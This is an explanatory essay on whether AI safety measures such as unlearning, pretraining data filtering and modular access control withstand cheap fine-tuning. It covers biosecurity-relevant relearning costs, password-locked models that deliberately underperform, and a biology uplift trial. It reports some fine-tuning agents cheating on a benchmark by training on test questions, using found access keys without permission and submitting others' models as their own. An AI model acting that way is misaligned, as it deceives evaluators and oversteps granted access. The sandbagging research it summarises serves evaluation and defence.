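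| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Every unlearning method that left the model useful lost more than 30 percentage points of its effect. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points. A model can hardly learn a broad range of biology from one update, so the knowledge must have been there already. Tamper attack resistance, which was designed to withstand fine-tuning, did hold up, but it left the model barely able to write.

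Unlearning was much more effective against people who could only write prompts. The strongest prompt attack raised the score under representation rerouting by just two points. A company that keeps its weights secret and doesn't let customers fine-tune the model can therefore get some protection from unlearning. It would lose most of that protection if it published the weights or somebody stole them.

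### How long filtered models hold out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used the full data for some and removed text related to biological threats for the others. The strictest filter discarded every document that a keyword list flagged, about 8% of the main training set. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions like those in WMDP-Bio but no worse on unrelated subjects.

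The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). That fits the idea that circuit breaking, unlike filtering, had left knowledge in the models for fine-tuning to uncover.

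The ten thousand steps used 305 million tokens, less than 0.1% of the number used in the model's original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if suitable text were already available.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing isn't a major obstacle, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the text needed for relearning to be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they think a good collection for relearning might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need considerable expert help. Nobody has measured how much worse relearning works with a cheaper collection, so the cost of the text is a guess.

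They also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, in the hope of making relearning harder still. It didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about biology to guess better on multiple-choice tests. (On the full WMDP-Bio test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is why the researchers used stricter versions of it.)

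### Finer filters and removable modules

Filtering out whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous parts, and it misses dangerous passages in documents that look harmless overall. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove a model's knowledge of it while keeping the rest of biology. In one version, medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder also replaced those tokens in the input.

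With hidden tokens, the largest model, at 1.8 billion weights, was so poor at medicine that an unfiltered model could match it with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. Filtering whole documents made medical training about 30 times less efficient. These figures are like compute-equivalent gains in reverse, and they are likewise a poor guide to the resources a repair would need.

Rathi and Radford compared filtered models with a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method. They measured how much fine-tuning each needed to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with medical documents filtered out needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The model that received medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them needed 3 times as many, and the model trained with those tokens hidden needed 13 times as many.

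The 1.5-fold advantage is much smaller than the tenfold one that O'Brien and colleagues found, even though both groups filtered whole documents. The two groups used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of success. On the evidence so far, relearning takes more training after filtering than after unlearning, but a developer can't count on a large difference without a fine-grained filter.

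A newer method gives each dangerous subject its own small, removable module in the network, alongside a large core. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. When the model trains on virology, for example, the virology module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time. The developer can later switch the module off, which removes most of the model's knowledge of that subject. One training run can therefore produce a full model for trusted users and a restricted one for everyone else. With filtering, the developer would have to train a separate model for each combination of subjects.

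Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and at every size GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering. When half the training text had no subject labels, GRAM did better than filtering. The filtered model then predicted text on the restricted subjects as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training. The GRAM model matched one that had completed 60%, so it still had a good deal of the knowledge. GRAM may have done better because a module that has started to specialise in a subject also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text about it.

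GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, and much better than an unlearning method. But the test was mild. It used about half a million tokens of fine-tuning text for each subject, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker could partly restore the missing knowledge even in a filtered model. Turning a module back on also restores the model's knowledge of that subject, a weakness that filtering doesn't have. A developer would have to delete the module before publishing the weights, and a thief who took the complete model would get the knowledge in all its modules.

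### Filtered biological models

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict how mutations affect an organism or to design new proteins. Many of these models have public weights. Some developers leave data on certain viruses out of training so that the models are less useful for making pathogens more dangerous.

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi, out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the version with 7 billion weights on some of the missing viruses and tested it on others. When the test virus was a close relative of those in the fine-tuning data, 50 steps were enough for the model to predict its sequence as well as it predicted harmless DNA. This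 took 0.72 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip.

The repair worked much less well on more distant relatives. In one test, 1,000 steps improved the model's predictions by about 20%, but they were still worse than its predictions for harmless DNA. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. So leaving out a single species gives almost no protection if the model can relearn from close relatives, but leaving out a whole branch may give some.

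Wei and colleagues also tested whether the model could rank mutations by their effect on a virus. They measured this with a correlation, where 0 means the ranking is useless and 1 means it is perfect. Fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, a large relative gain. The model was still poor at the task, as were the unfiltered models whose performance it was approaching. They also found that the filtered model's activations contained some useful information before any fine-tuning. A simple statistical method using this information performed about as well as an unfiltered model.

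Nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2, so it is hard to say how much of the missing ability the fine-tuning restored. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training filtered and unfiltered versions of the protein model ESM-2, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The loss grew with model size, because the filtered models gained only 36% as much from scaling as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations. For other proteins, they gained 99% as much.

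Fine-tuning on the missing proteins closed the gap at every model size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 chip-hours, cost between $47 and $79, and used less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. The estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that most of the relevant protein data is public. Further training on data that the filter had allowed also recovered part of the loss.

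The computation needed for relearning rose with model size, from at most 4.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations with 650 million weights to between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ with 3 billion. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that this could become a real obstacle to relearning in much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less relearning as a share of their original training. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Rathi and Radford's larger models also trained on more data, so a smaller share can still be a larger amount. Neither study tested models close to the size of a frontier model.

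These experiments measured how well models predict viral sequences, and nobody knows how such scores translate into an ability to cause harm. They do show that filtering makes relearning only slightly harder when the missing data is free to download. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the data or to the models. Their results give some reason to think controlling data would work, since the models learned little about a virus family from data on other families.

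### Looking the answer up

Retrieval makes relearning unnecessary for many facts, as long as the model recognises what it needs to look up and understands what it finds.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that another model wrote from summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for non-experts without the summary and trivial with it. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the summary. Filtering had removed the facts from the models' weights, but the models could still use those facts when the prompt supplied them.

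Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from. The models often failed even when the answer was in their context. Combining circuit breaking with filtering therefore made up for some of the weaknesses of each. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and then gave it the summary, every defence failed, including the combined one.

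O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search engine could find the same text without a model, so the model may add little risk. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so when the person needs help understanding the text or using it to solve a particular problem, and it doesn't apply to a model acting on its own.

The test also made retrieval look easier than it may be in practice, because each answer was in one short passage. A harder task might need facts from many sources and enough background to tell which ones matter. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could produce medical words but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A few retrieved pages might not help such a model much. Filtering probably protects best when the knowledge is secret, scattered or useless without a good grounding in the subject. But the evidence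 for this comes from small models, and Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn what it needs from a few examples supplied by a search tool.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could take advantage of this weakness by training one filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to the withheld documents. This works only while the developer controls the weights and the documents are hard to find elsewhere.

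Filtering also works better on some skills than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise scientific knowledge because a model learns such facts from a small part of its training data. Tendencies such as producing toxic text don't depend on particular facts, and filtering has been much less reliable against them. General skills such as programming and planning are also hard to filter out, because a developer could not remove everything that teaches them without ruining the model for ordinary work.

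## Small fine-tunes that unlock or add a skill

Fine-tuning can restore facts that a developer tried to remove, and it can also improve skills such as mathematics and programming. Some of the best-known results needed only a thousand examples, or even one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) frames researchers' disagreement about such training as whether it makes behaviour the model could already produce more likely, or adds behaviour that was out of its reach. Unlocking a skill usually takes little data and computing. Teaching one from nothing may take far more, so anyone who relies on a missing skill for safety needs to know whether fine-tuning would unlock the skill or have to teach it.

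### How a small fine-tune works

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects questions with good answers, usually written by a person or a stronger model. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token of the answer, given the text before it. The main training uses the same procedure.

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers. In GRPO, a widely used method, each round has four steps:

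1. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each attempt.
4. Training makes attempts that scored above the average more likely, and the others less likely.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average is 0.125, so the success counts as +0.875 and each failure as −0.125. If all eight fail, every attempt counts as zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

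Both kinds of training can change all of a model's weights or only a few numbers. The weights in one part of a network form a table, W, with d₁ rows and d₂ columns. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves W alone and trains two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

W′ = W + BA

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, so training sets r(d₁ + d₂) numbers instead of d₁ × d₂. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter with r = 8 has 65,536 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. For Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about 7 billion weights, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) gives totals of 2.5 million numbers at r = 1 (roughly 0.03% of the model) and 81 million at r = 32 (roughly 1%). Adapters take less memory to train, and people can share them as small files.

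### A thousand examples

In early 2025, many researchers were trying to reproduce OpenAI's first reasoning models, often with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, instead used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each, and selected examples that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers also kept the model from stopping too early by replacing its end-of-reasoning marker with "Wait".

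Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) prices at a few tens of dollars. An H100 can do at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations in that time. The main training of a language model takes about six calculations per weight for each token, so training 32 billion weights on one trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²³ calculations, or about 8,000 times as many. Models like this one train on several trillion tokens, so the actual difference is larger.

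The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Trained on a thousand examples picked at random from the same pool, the model scored only 36.7% on the 30 AIME problems. Training on all 59,000 took 394 chip-hours, and the resulting model solved one more problem than the one trained on the chosen thousand. By the researchers' automatic grading, only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen set were correct, which suggests that the model was learning how to work through a problem more than it was learning mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model gained the ability to reason during its main training and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

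Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, tested a similar idea. They fine-tuned the same model on 817 examples and reached 57.1% on the same competition. They then used the same examples on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and design whose main training had included poorer mathematics and code. It scored 10.0%. The examples were worth little without the earlier preparation, as we'd expect if they mainly unlock something. (The exact gain is uncertain. Ye and colleagues measured the original Qwen2.5 model at 16.5%, ten points below the figure in *s1*.)

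The low training cost doesn't include the work of finding the examples. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems, used strong models to discard the easy ones, and personally reviewed the solutions. Both groups published their data, so others can skip this work. But there may be no published dataset for a dangerous skill, and making one could cost much more than the training.

### One example and thirteen numbers

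Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, produced the same score.

Many other problems also brought large gains when used alone. One of them asks for the speed of the wind pressing on a sail. The original model could already do nearly all of it, and 57.8% of its answers were "12.7" or "12.70". The answer key had 12.8, which is slightly wrong. It is hard to see what mathematics the model could have learned from this, and some of the gain was unrelated to mathematics. On some training problems, the model may have improved mainly by learning to format its answers correctly. Rewarding the model only for more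 varied output, without checking any answers, raised the score by 27.4 points. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also describes how even random or incorrect rewards can improve the mathematics scores of one family of models.

Training on a single example can still take a lot of computation. The model made 1,024 attempts at the problem in each of more than 1,500 training steps, for a total of over 1.5 million attempts. The gains can also extend to other subjects. In *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology.

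The change to the model can be as small as the data. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) shrank the adapter to 13 trainable numbers, which take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text. Training them with reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much arithmetic, so the model must already have had almost all of the skill. Supervised training needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well, perhaps because it also makes the model copy the wording and style of its examples.

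### Counting what the original model can already do

If reinforcement learning only unlocks skills, the original model should be able to solve the same problems given enough attempts. Suppose training raises the success rate on a problem from 2% to 60%. The original model would have an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If the original model never solved a problem in a very large number of attempts, but the trained model did, that would be evidence that training added a skill.

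Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this. The researchers read the original model's solutions to 25 of its hardest problems in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. In programming, a solution has to pass a whole set of tests, which is almost impossible by luck.

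Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's answers, can add new ways of reasoning. This complicates the results with a thousand examples, because the examples in *s1* came from Gemini and some of those in *LIMO* came from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The trained models may have learned something from these teacher models as well as using abilities they already had.

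Research in 2026 gives evaluators good reasons not to assume that reinforcement learning can't teach a model a dangerous task just because the original model failed it in a thousand attempts. The conclusion about reinforcement learning would otherwise make this a convenient test.

### What changed in 2026

Some new work supports the unlocking view. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen3 model whose AIME score rose from 10.0% to 19.3% after reinforcement learning. They had the original model write the answers but used the trained model's word wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly concludes that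 this training changes which answers the model gives but leaves its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

Other work found a flaw in the comparison. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is already almost certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score. It can still lower the score on other problems by making the model's answers less varied. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in a model that went through its training problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average single-attempt score on two difficult benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its 256-attempt score fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

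Although the average fell, some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training. More problems went from solvable to unsolvable. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, the 256-attempt score on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. They used rewards of +1 and −1, so even a group of eight failures could push the model away from its wrong answers, which the version of GRPO described above can't do.

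The clearest evidence of new skills comes from Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on a game of rewriting strings of letters, so they knew exactly what it had seen. The harder puzzles needed more steps than would fit in an answer, so the model could solve them only by combining several steps into one. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the puzzles at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it could solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts, using shortcuts that had never appeared in its main training.

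Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved the harder circuits even in 1,024 attempts. Afterwards, with 16 attempts per circuit, it solved 27 of 40 at the easiest of four hard levels and 4 of 40 at the hardest. On 7 of 9 circuits, it also correctly applied a kind of shortcut that training had never required.

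However, the models could already do the individual steps before this training, and most of the puzzles in the letter game's training set were easy enough to solve without shortcuts. The shortcuts never appeared reliably when the main training had shown the steps mostly in isolation rather than one after another.

### When the parts are there but the whole is not

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, investigated what a model needs before reinforcement learning can work. The tasks combined two simple operations on a five-digit string: moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Qu gave three small models different amounts of supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows single-attempt success on combined tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

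| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

Models that had learned the two operations separately could do each almost perfectly, but two of the three gained nothing from reinforcement learning because they never completed a combined task. A hundred examples were enough for reinforcement learning to start working. The third model, Gemma, did benefit, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes may have been enough. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of algebra problems, where reinforcement learning extended the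 skill to longer chains only if the model had first seen some short ones.

One of Qu's results shows that testing skills one at a time can miss a skill that a model can use in combination with others. Some models were trained on the second operation only within 300 combined examples. They scored 0% or 1% when asked to do it alone, but they sometimes completed tasks that required it, and reinforcement learning raised their success on combined tasks to between 17% and 40%.

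How rare can success be before reinforcement learning stops working? Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models on a puzzle in which a key sometimes stops working and the player has to switch to another tool. In most runs, the model learned to switch for every kind of obstacle or for none. What predicted the outcome was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt made the switch and won. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and training uses G groups of N attempts, that number is:

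E = G × [1 − (1 − q)ᴺ]

About 35 such groups gave even odds that the model would learn to switch. For the earlier example of a weak step that succeeds 2% of the time, reaching 35 takes about 235 groups of eight attempts, or 1,900 attempts. If the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, it takes 35 million. These figures are rough guides at best, because the threshold comes from tiny models playing one game and moved when the researchers changed the training method. But the principle held up well. No model had learned one particular switch on the original budget, but with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it, against a prediction of 15.1.

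A model that fails a task a thousand times may therefore still be able to learn it, because a training run can make millions of attempts and build up from easier tasks. Much of the dispute now seems to come from people studying models with different starting abilities. If a model sometimes completes the whole task, reinforcement learning can make it reliable. If it can do all the parts but never combines them, a few demonstrations may be enough to get training started. If it lacks one of the parts, a reward for the final answer gives it nothing to build on, and it has to be taught that part. A more detailed reward can sometimes teach it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* finds that frequent, accurate feedback can produce behaviour that the original model almost never showed.

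### Models built to hide a skill

All these experiments start with a model that seems to be trying, but evaluators also need to know whether fine-tuning would reveal a skill that a model withholds on purpose. Few natural cases exist, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) created some in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without using the password.

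Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer carries so little information. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

Results were worse when good demonstrations weren't available. Training on answers from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, made the locked models better than Llama but often left them far below their real ability, however many answers the researchers used. This would be a serious problem if a model's hidden skill exceeded that of anyone who could demonstrate it. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the skill in programming, where the locked model still got some answers right. Reinforcement learning did poorly in mathematics when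 the locked model imitated a model so weak that it almost never got an answer right, for the same reason as in Qu's experiments.

Later studies tried other ways to bring out the hidden skill. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report that the main finding of *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 study by Hofstätter and colleagues, was that fine-tuning brought out the hidden skills, while steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's activations, did not. Le and colleagues found a method that did as well as fine-tuning on eleven locked models. It sets one feature of the model's activations to roughly the value it has when the model answers honestly, and it recovered at least 94% of the hidden performance. The change had to reach a threshold, and one that fell slightly short had no effect. The feature depended on how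 the researchers had trained the model to underperform, and hardly at all on the subject it was hiding.

Fine-tuning is less useful for proving that a model was underperforming deliberately. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors had to work out which models were holding back. Training on a single example exposed a password-locked model called Cedar, but it also improved some honest models, and the auditors wrongly continued to suspect one of them, Baobab. Whether a model underperformed deliberately matters when deciding whether to trust it, but it matters much less to the weakest-link argument, because one training example was enough to bring out the skill in both cases.

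Password locks may be easier to break than the ways a real model would hide a skill. Greenblatt and colleagues usually added the lock to a finished model, and in a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock. A real model might also use a more complicated method than checking for a password. If it deliberately failed every attempt during reinforcement learning, there would be no successes to reward. Supervised training on good demonstrations would still work, since it doesn't depend on the model's own attempts. These experiments therefore show that fine-tuning is a strong test for hidden skills when good demonstrations exist. They provide little evidence about absent skills, because the researchers knew in every case that the skill was there.

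### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights. Anyone can fine-tune them, and the release can't be undone. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning with web browsing. For hacking, they trained it as a programming agent on security challenges.

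The results were reassuring by the standards of the time. The fine-tuned model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability in both areas. It might have slightly extended what open models could do in biology, but not substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level on most of the biology tests.

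This is some of the best evidence that a fine-tune can't repair everything. OpenAI had expert staff, a well-developed training system and every reason to search thoroughly, and few attackers in 2025 could have done better. It also combined fine-tuning with tools, as a real attacker would. But the test covered only two areas and one year's training methods, while the weights will remain available as methods improve. The comparison with other open models supports a narrower conclusion than the comparison with the threshold, namely that the release added little risk to what already existed. Each release in a series could meet that standard while the best open model became steadily more dangerous.

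### AI agents that do the fine-tuning

Until recently, a fine-tune needed somebody who knew how to choose data, set up the training and notice when it was going wrong. AI agents can now do much of this. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned, a target benchmark, and ten hours on one H100. The agent has to find or make the data, choose a method, run the training and improve the result. By March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions that the models' developers had fine-tuned for general use.

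That is a large gap, but someone repairing a model's weakest capability wants to add one skill rather than build a good general assistant. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software tools correctly, higher than Google's own fine-tuned version. At the prices quoted for *s1*, ten hours on one chip would cost a few tens of dollars, plus the cost of running the agent.

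Agents and the software around them have improved since then. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raised scores on the benchmark by organising the agent's search for data or giving the agent fixed steps for planning, training and testing. RSI-Dojo itself generates practice tasks that developers can use to make a model better at training other models. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests another such system on the benchmark's 28 combinations of model and task, alongside newer agents such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

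All four models in the benchmark are small, with at most about 4 billion weights. Each task also has an automatic score that the agent can use to check its progress, but many dangerous skills have no such score. Agents also do worse when a problem needs a new approach, as in the experiments where millions of extra tokens brought almost no improvement on the AIME.

Some of the agents cheated by training on the test questions, using access keys they had found to generate data without permission, or downloading a version that somebody else had already fine-tuned and submitting it as their own work. Training on the test questions would be useless to an attacker who wanted a real skill, but downloading a model that already has the skill would be the easiest way to add it.

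## Deficits that resist cheap repair

Cheap repairs to skills such as programming are common partly because so many people want them. The same demand also provides the best case for the weakest-link argument. If well-funded groups badly want models to have a skill, and models still lack it after years of effort, an easy repair probably doesn't exist, because somebody would already have made a $5,000 repair if the result were worth billions.

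Weakness at research is a good example of a deficit that resists cheap repair. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) notes that leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. These companies can change anything about their models and have far more computing power than almost any attacker. Even so, when Epoch AI gave six recent models some of its own work in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of its staff. An attacker with a few thousand dollars is unlikely to succeed quickly where these companies have not.

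This reasoning is much weaker for skills that companies have little reason to train, since a gap there may remain only because few people have tried to close it.

### What makes a repair hard

Most repairs that work well rely on quick feedback, existing text or existing software. The table sorts deficits by which of these is missing.

| What makes repair hard | Repairs it obstructs | Example | A possible way round |
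|---|---|---|---|
| No quick check of success | Reinforcement learning, voting, repeated attempts | Choosing a research project | A good substitute score |
| No training data | Supervised fine-tuning, retrieval | A method nobody has written down | An expert who will demonstrate it |
| Tacit physical skill | Anything that changes only software | Delicate laboratory work | A trained person or a robot |
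| Irreversible failure | Repeated attempts, practice on the real target | Breaking into a guarded network | A realistic copy to practise on |
| Learning over weeks | Scaffolds with a short memory | Getting to know an organisation | Good notes, or regular fine-tuning |

Slow checking can make an otherwise inexpensive method impractical. In the earlier example of a skill that succeeds 2% of the time, reinforcement learning needed roughly 1,900 attempts to get started. A computer might run and check that many attempts at programming problems in hours. If each attempt were a week-long experiment, a laboratory that ran one at a time would need more than 36 years.

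Missing data is a smaller obstacle when a model's answers can be checked quickly, because reinforcement learning lets the model produce its own examples. When a developer has neither data nor a quick check, it has to pay experts to write or grade examples. For the same reason, the text for retraining a filtered model may cost more than the computing.

Irreversible failure changes the arithmetic of trying again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of ending the whole effort, for instance because a security team notices. With no other limit on attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is:

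P = p / [p + (1 − p)d]

A system that succeeds on 2% of attempts will eventually succeed if it can keep retrying. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of ending the effort, its chance of ever succeeding falls to 9%, and if the first failure always ends it, to 2%. An attacker can avoid much of this risk by practising on a copy of the target, so the protection from limiting retries depends on how hard the target is to copy.

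### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Physical skill seems the hardest of these deficits to repair, because a language model has no hands and people find it hard to put manual technique into words. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help with it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 77 of 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

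The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five tasks, which together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used a model. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks.

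| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (p = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (p = 0.025) |
| A typical task, estimated from all the tasks together | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74–2.62) |

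The models made no significant difference to the main result, or to any single task when the analysis included everyone, but this doesn't show that they were useless. The interval for the main result includes effects ranging from a three-quarters reduction in success to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

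Other measures were more favourable to the models. People who had the models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The estimate of 1.42 for a typical task also favours the models, but the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that manual skill was the obstacle. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, a task expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that video conveyed some of the technique that text could not. Far more people failed at the later tasks. In one, the models often gave wrong answers to questions about sequences and materials, and model users asked for the right materials no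 more often than the internet-only group did. Better models or specialised software could correct these failures of knowledge and reasoning without anyone improving their manual skills.

In other respects the trial was easier than a real project. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain their own materials, and worked on separate tasks that the researchers had partly simplified. Completing all three central tasks would not show that someone could do the whole job independently.

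*Novices did much better with models on tasks done entirely on a computer.* In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63–6.87). The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the view that much of a model's help is lost when the work moves from the computer to the lab.

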